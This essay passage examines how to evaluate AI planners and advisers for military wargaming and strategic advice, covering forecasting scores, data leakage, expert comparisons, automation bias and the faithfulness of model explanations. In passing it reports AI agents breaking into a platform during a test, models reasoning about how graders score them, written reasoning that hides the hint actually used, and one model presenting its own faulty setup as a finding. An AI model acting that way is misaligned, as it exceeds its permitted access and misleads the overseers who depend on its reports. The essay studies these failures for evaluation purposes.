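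The Air Force's account of DASH-3 does not explain who judged the plans or what made one "viable and tactically valid". Without those details, the low human score is hard to interpret. People may have been rushed, but the standard may also have favored what software does well, such as calculating fuel for every aircraft. If the judges applied the same constraints that programmers had built into the software, its 97 percent score would be closer to verification than validation. Officers who had not taken part could settle the question by scoring the plans without knowing which came from software.

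The comparison also sets the best software against typical human performance. Suppose six programs each produce valid plans 90 percent of the time, and judges score 33 plans from each. There is about a 60 percent chance that at least one program will get 32 or more plans right, a score of at least 97 percent. Such luck can't explain a lead of 49 points over people, but it could make a good program look almost perfect. Retesting the winner on new problems would show how much of its score was luck.

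Breaking Defense (2026) called the DASH-3 results a "stark contrast" to other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms had made subtle errors. Some of the improvement is probably real, because developers had only two weeks to build the DASH-2 software, and in one case a single adjustment would have raised validity from 70 percent to more than 90, removing at least two thirds of the invalid plans. But the Air Force also reported the results differently, since the 97 percent describes only the best performer. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the battle management team, said it had observed no hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact). That is encouraging, although observers are most likely to miss errors that are subtle.

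The experiments continued in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported faster decisions and better teamwork between people and software in July, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covered another round in September.

In reporting its results, the Air Force refers to "AI systems" and "algorithms" rather than specifically to language models, so the results are evidence about planning software in general. They also concern problems with many physical limits that a planner can calculate, such as how far an aircraft can fly before it runs out of fuel. A program could produce valid plans 97 percent of the time and still be unable to predict whether the enemy would negotiate after the strike.

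### Should language models play?

In CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Dan Tadross argue for using language models much more widely in war games. A typical American government game costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Senior officials are hard to book, and Chinese or Russian players with government connections are even harder to find. Models could take these players' places, and the savings would pay for more games.

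They also want designers to use AI to write several scenarios instead of one. If a game begins with China mobilized for war and American forces out of position, those starting conditions largely determine the outcome. Varying them is a good answer to Levine's objection to single scenarios, and it doesn't require a model to imitate anyone accurately.

The case for AI players is weaker. Jensen and colleagues cite studies in which model-generated answers mirrored those of various human groups, but Solopova and colleagues later found that models were poor stand-ins for graduate students once a crisis developed. Tadross also worked for Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon. Jensen and colleagues' institutional proposals would be useful whether people or models played the games. They want designers to record every prompt, label the data and test when the logic of a decision breaks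 down, and they want the armed services to study how best to train people to work with models.

In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Margo Cohen (2026) doubts that a language model will ever conduct a matrix game as an expert does. In a matrix game, players propose actions and argue about why they should succeed. Cohen thinks the discussion is often more valuable than the ending and depends on how odd people are, individually and in groups. People hold grudges against the facilitator, like some players more than others, and forget things in ways that nobody fully understands. A model has none of these personal histories and can draw on far more information than any official. She also doubts that a model would keep a secret, and cites the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

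Some of these differences are easier to reduce than she suggests. A designer can withhold information from a model or tell it to distrust an ally, though experiments would have to show whether the result resembles a real official's distrust. Human players can be "ersatz people" too, as Levine complained. Cohen's case is strongest for games meant to reveal how people think. Panda and Reddie make the same point in War on the Rocks. They call it a "category error" to treat games played entirely by language models as war gaming, because they see war gaming as a way to study human thinking and such games as a search for the best moves.

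A 2025 commentary in Defense One takes a middle position, judging uses of AI by whether people can check the results. It considers AI relatively sound for running many versions of a well-understood game, or for helping to design a new game on a familiar topic, because people can compare the output with what they already know. This test is useful, but it excludes most of the questions on which governments would most like advice.

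### When a model judges its own plan

A language model can also act as umpire. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, a system in which AI can carry out every stage of a game. According to *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, the system can respond to any move a player makes and add unexpected events. This removes the need for a fixed menu like Payne's, but the same model can now both propose an action and decide whether it works.

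Suppose officials want to reopen a port that an enemy has closed, and are considering either a night raid or a naval escort for merchant ships. The raid would actually succeed 30 percent of the time and the escort 50 percent. The model estimates the escort's chances correctly, but its training data included so many stories of daring raids that it gives the raid an 80 percent chance. It recommends the raid when it advises the officials, and when it umpires their war games, it rules that the raid succeeds in about 80 of 100. The officials see 80 successes against 50 and choose the worse plan. Running another thousand games would only make the wrong figure look more precise.

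The Air Battle Model could make a similar mistake about radar jamming, but people wrote the plans it tested. When the adviser and the umpire share a mistaken belief, the plans that reach officials will tend to be those the umpire overrates. A second umpire with different beliefs could expose the problem. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies the practices of traditional war game umpires to AI judges, warns that an umpire can become the dominant player and that a game can look valid while deceiving the decision-maker.

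*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 unclassified studies and argued that AI systems were rapidly approaching expert ability in strategic planning and would one day surpass it. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that no war game using a language model should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. Glenn Matlin and Mark Riedl worked on both papers, and the two positions are compatible because officials can't benefit from a model's ability if they can't tell when it is wrong.

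A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers use safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. A safety case is auditable if an outsider can trace each claim to its evidence. For the port game, one claim might be that the model's rulings match those of independent naval officers, with rulings by both on the same moves as evidence. Another might be that the recommendation stays the same under a different umpire. The first claim would fail here, so the raid would never reach the officials as a finding.

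Matlin and Riedl name five failure modes. Taken in their plain sense, they could appear in the port game as follows:

- Decision laundering: an official who already wanted a raid cites the 80 percent as independent support.
- Adjudication opacity: the umpire tells a convincing story about a surprised garrison, but nobody can trace the 80 percent to any evidence.
- Role collapse: the model playing the enemy stops defending the enemy's interests and gives up the port because that makes a neat ending.
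- Escalation-through-adjudication: the umpire rules that the raid has led to a wider war, although no player chose one. An experiment that counted only the players' moves would miss this.
- Failure of strategic imagination: nobody in the game considers using a different port.

Matlin and Riedl think ordinary benchmarks can't establish safety in such games. They would use the games today to stress-test AI agents that might influence decisions. Failure in a game is a good reason to distrust an agent, but passing isn't enough reason to rely on it.

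Their rule is right for results that officials would have to take on trust, such as a success rate or an enemy's reaction. It seems too broad if it also covers suggestions that people can check. If a model-run game leads an officer to notice that a plan has no fuel depot, the officer can confirm this from the plan. The estimate of the Viet Cong's supply needs in SIGMA I-64 was useful because people could check it too.

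### Approving a model that keeps changing

The Pentagon's rules on verification, validation and accreditation tie approval to a stated purpose. Read strictly, they imply that replacing the language model in a product requires new evidence, even if the product's name and interface stay the same. It is less clear which uses the rules cover. A language model that umpires a war game fits the idea of a simulation, but one that drafts a plan in a headquarters may not, and the same system could do both.

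Other policies push toward faster replacement. As Kane and Chaudhry explain, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance, which includes showing that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but did not assign the work to an office or direct money to it. Models can also change for reasons unrelated to quality. In May, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply models for its most secret networks from one to eight.

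Thirty days may be enough to test a model that drafts tactical plans. Suppose the old model's plans are valid 90 percent of the time and the new one's only 80 percent. Judges would need to score about 200 plans from each model to have a four in five chance of detecting the drop with a standard statistical test. At 15 minutes a plan, scoring each new model would take 50 hours. If all eight companies released four models a year, scoring them would take 1,600 hours, or roughly one officer's working year. The testers would also need to keep the problems secret so that no model could learn the answers in training.

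In a war game, testers should replace the players and the umpire one at a time. Otherwise they may be unable to explain a change in the results, as happened with Carmonette in 1985.

Strategic advice is much harder to retest, because nobody can tell within a month whether 200 recommendations about ending a war were right or wrong. Forecasts of real events take months or years to resolve, and by then the armed forces may have replaced the model that made them.

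## Scoring an advisor's judgment against outcomes and experts

A government may never learn whether a recommendation about ending a war was right, but the recommendation usually rests on forecasts that the government can check. An advisor that proposes a blockade may expect the enemy to negotiate within 60 days, and the government can see after 60 days whether that happened. Researchers can score the advisor's forecasts of future events, test it on past events, or compare its answers with those of experts.

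### Forecasts of unsettled events

The usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an advisor gives an 80 percent chance that two states will sign a ceasefire this month, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if they sign and 0.8², or 0.64, if they don't. An advisor who answers 50 percent to every question always gets 0.25.

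Scorers average the results over many questions, and an advisor does best by reporting an honest estimate. An advisor who puts the chance of a ceasefire at 70 percent can expect a score (lower is better) of 0.21 for saying so, 0.25 for hedging at 50 percent and 0.30 for claiming a ceasefire is certain.

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs regular contests between AI forecasting programs (bots) and professional forecasters. It uses a different score, on which zero means the two sides did equally well and a negative number means the professionals won. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score for six seasons.

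| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either side could be a few points better, but a human lead as large as those of 2025 is very unlikely. The summer result is also for a team of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

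ForecastBench, another running comparison, tests AI systems against superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) contrasted two guesses about when AI would match them. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Cowen's guess now looks much better. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

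Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the claim. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answering new questions. The company had a commercial reason to object, but comparing forecasters who answered different questions does require statistical adjustments that can go wrong. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that most of the questions settled by then were short-term.

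Some ForecastBench questions come with the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on events. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that by August no forecaster, human or machine, had reliably beaten the price it was given. A program could therefore do well on these questions by copying the price, but an official with a secret question about an enemy's plans won't have a price to give it. AI forecasts can still be useful alongside market prices. The system described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) did worse than the prices on a difficult set of questions, but combining the two gave better results than the prices alone.

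Superforecasters are a reasonable yardstick for near-term questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that, in a 2022 tournament on dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, they did about as well overall as specialists on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Some skeptics have also changed their minds about AI, including de Neufville, who by August 2026 had dropped his earlier view that language models were far from human performance (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026), though he was by then working with an AI forecasting company.

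### Tests on past events

Testing a language model on past crises is faster than waiting for new ones, but its training text may include the outcomes, a problem researchers call leakage. For example, a model asked to "forecast" American losses in the Gulf War would probably beat most analysts of 1991, because it was trained on text that includes the answer.

Leakage can happen even if the model never read about the event in training. A web search may return an article written after the event. The question itself may be a clue, since people rarely ask whether an obscure border incident led to a war unless it did. Developers may also adjust a system to do well on the same cases they later use to test it.

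Moderate leakage can look like skill. Suppose a model has memorized how 30 of 100 past crises ended and answers 50 percent for the other 70. Its average Brier score is 0.7 × 0.25, or 0.175. A forecaster who knew none of the outcomes would get about the same score by giving one outcome a 77 percent chance in every crisis and being right 77 percent of the time. Officials who saw only the average could mistake the model for that forecaster, but the model would do no better than chance in a new crisis.

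Several papers have tested language models on past questions and claimed that the models beat superforecasters. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* treats none of these results as conclusive, partly because many of the papers acknowledge problems with leakage. The research group Epoch AI notes that ForecastBench avoids leakage because nobody knows the outcomes when the models answer.

Leakage usually helps the model, so a failure on past events is more informative than a success. This reverses Hodges's argument from an unfavorable case. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Leakage from the 2026 papers would have raised the models' scores, so it can't explain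 the failure.

### Rare events and advice that changes the outcome

Scoring works poorly for the events that matter most to governments, because those events are rare. Suppose the true chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon is 1 percent a year. A careful advisor says 1 percent every year, and a complacent one says 0.01 percent. In each quiet year the complacent advisor gets the lower, and therefore better, Brier score, by about 0.0001. The chance of 50 quiet years in a row is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent, so the complacent advisor will probably still be ahead after half a century. An attack in the following year would reverse the ranking, since the careful advisor would score 0.98 that year and the complacent one almost exactly 1.

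Testers can get more data by asking about smaller events that happen often enough to score forecasts against. ForecastBench, for example, takes some of its questions from ACLED, a database of armed conflict. But an advisor that predicts well whether clashes will increase next month may still predict poorly when a leader would use a nuclear weapon.

Following good advice can remove the evidence that it was good. Suppose an advisor gives a 70 percent chance that a neighbor will invade if the government does nothing, and a 20 percent chance if it sends troops to the border. The government sends troops, and nobody invades. The 20 percent forecast gets a good score of 0.04. The 70 percent forecast, which was the reason for sending the troops, can't be scored because the government acted. The government would have seen the same result if the neighbor had never planned to invade.

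Scoring only the forecasts for the option that governments chose would be misleading too. Governments are most likely to send troops when the danger is greatest, so reinforced borders might suffer more invasions than unguarded ones even if troops prevent invasions. Medical researchers avoid this problem by assigning treatments at random, but no government would choose at random whether to defend its border. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions, but his first open question is whether it can also make the "if X, then Y" forecasts that strategic advice depends on.

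### Comparisons with experts

When events can't settle a question, researchers can check whether a model agrees with experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well language models could judge proposals for AI safety research. The test covers research judgment rather than military strategy, but both often require choosing between plans before anyone can know which is better.

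Ten researchers, first alone and then after discussions in pairs, rated 135 proposals written by a language model. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and had rated one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. Each model predicted which proposal the researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other experts.

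If the 92 pairs are independent, the standard error of the 60 percent figure is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 92), or about 5 percentage points. The 95 percent interval is therefore about 50 to 70 percent, so the best model may have done hardly better than chance. Testers would need about 200 pairs to have a four in five chance of distinguishing a true rate of 60 percent from 50 percent. The actual uncertainty is greater, because the 92 pairs came from only 50 proposals and some proposals appeared in ten pairs, so a model that misjudged one of those proposals could get ten answers wrong.

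Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score about 40 to 60 percent. All the other models that Baig and colleagues tested scored in that range, so small differences between them mean little. The evidence that these models fall short of the experts is stronger.

The experts are not a firm standard either. Before their discussions, they agreed on only 53 percent of comparisons between proposals on the same topic. Agreement reached 68 percent only for the judgments they felt strongly about after discussion. A commenter on the announcement of *TASTE* calculated that the experts had spent about ten minutes on each proposal. Nobody tested their labels by carrying out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with them may sometimes have been right.

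Models do much better when an experiment can settle the matter. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight research problems and had a separate program run the experiments they designed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the human experts, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Models may do better here because the test used results instead of opinions, or because designing an experiment is a different skill from choosing what to study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) supports the second explanation. In its test, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

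Epoch AI used a more practical standard, asking whether it would accept the work from an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports how six models did on tasks from Epoch's own research and publishing. None met the standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let a model judge its own plans.

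Epoch's tasks also test research judgment rather than strategy, but a military staff could copy the method because graders can find many errors without waiting for an outcome. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described an earlier round in which the leading models met only 65 percent of Epoch's requirements on average. In that round, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in its own experiment, which kept 22 percent of the runs from returning an answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A supervisor who read the setup could catch this mistake the same day.

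### Persuasion and automation bias

A busy official may skip such checks and judge an AI advisor by how convincing it sounds, which is a poor test. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that the methods that made language models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The participants were members of the public discussing political issues, and ministers may be harder to persuade.

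In an invented example, two advisors are each right 60 percent of the time. The first convinces officials in 70 percent of the cases where it is right and 20 percent of those where it is wrong. When it convinces them, it is right 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.08), or 84 percent, of the time. The second is so eloquent that it convinces them in 90 percent of the cases where it is right and 80 percent of those where it is wrong. When it convinces them, it is right only 63 percent of the time, so officials learn almost nothing about whether it is right from finding it convincing.

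People may also follow a machine that has made no argument. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82 percent to 46 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

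In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a national security task. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was greatest among those who knew a little, and it leveled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public rather than officers, so the result is better evidence of what training might do than of how often a real staff would make mistakes.

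Too little trust can do as much harm as too much. LeMay and McNamara rejected SIGMA's warning about bombing North Vietnam, which proved correct. Armed forces therefore need to measure how often their officers accept bad suggestions and how often they reject good ones. They could do this in exercises where the organizers know which suggestions are wrong.

### What a model's explanation reveals

An official who doubts a language model's recommendation can ask for its reasons, but the model writes its explanation as more text, which may leave out what actually determined the answer. With RAND's automated leaders, an analyst could read the actual rule that had produced the decision.

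In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what determined their answers. They added hints about the answer to questions. When the models had evidently used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Developers have since replaced both models, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but the experiment still shows that a plausible chain of reasoning can omit the deciding factor.

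Explanations can be useful clues, however. Baig and colleagues asked models to justify their choices between research proposals. When both proposals answered the same question, 42 percent of the justifications suggested that the model had focused on how well each one answered it, although the instructions said not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the focus on the question had lowered accuracy, because the comparison covered only 18 pairs and the gain amounts to about three of them.

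Baig and colleagues also found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Order has nothing to do with a proposal's quality, so a justification that mentions only quality omits part of what produced the probability, and a reader who saw only one order couldn't detect the omission.

Models may also write what they expect a grader to reward. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded. Testers can't assume that a model has ignored grading just because it doesn't mention it. OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

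Users can test a model's explanation by changing the fact it relies on. Suppose a model recommends escorting merchant ships because the enemy has few submarines. An officer can tell it that the enemy has many and ask again. If the recommendation stays the same, the number of submarines probably wasn't the deciding reason, though the model might have another good reason. If the recommendation changes, the explanation was probably accurate, but the officer still needs intelligence reports to find out how many submarines the enemy has.
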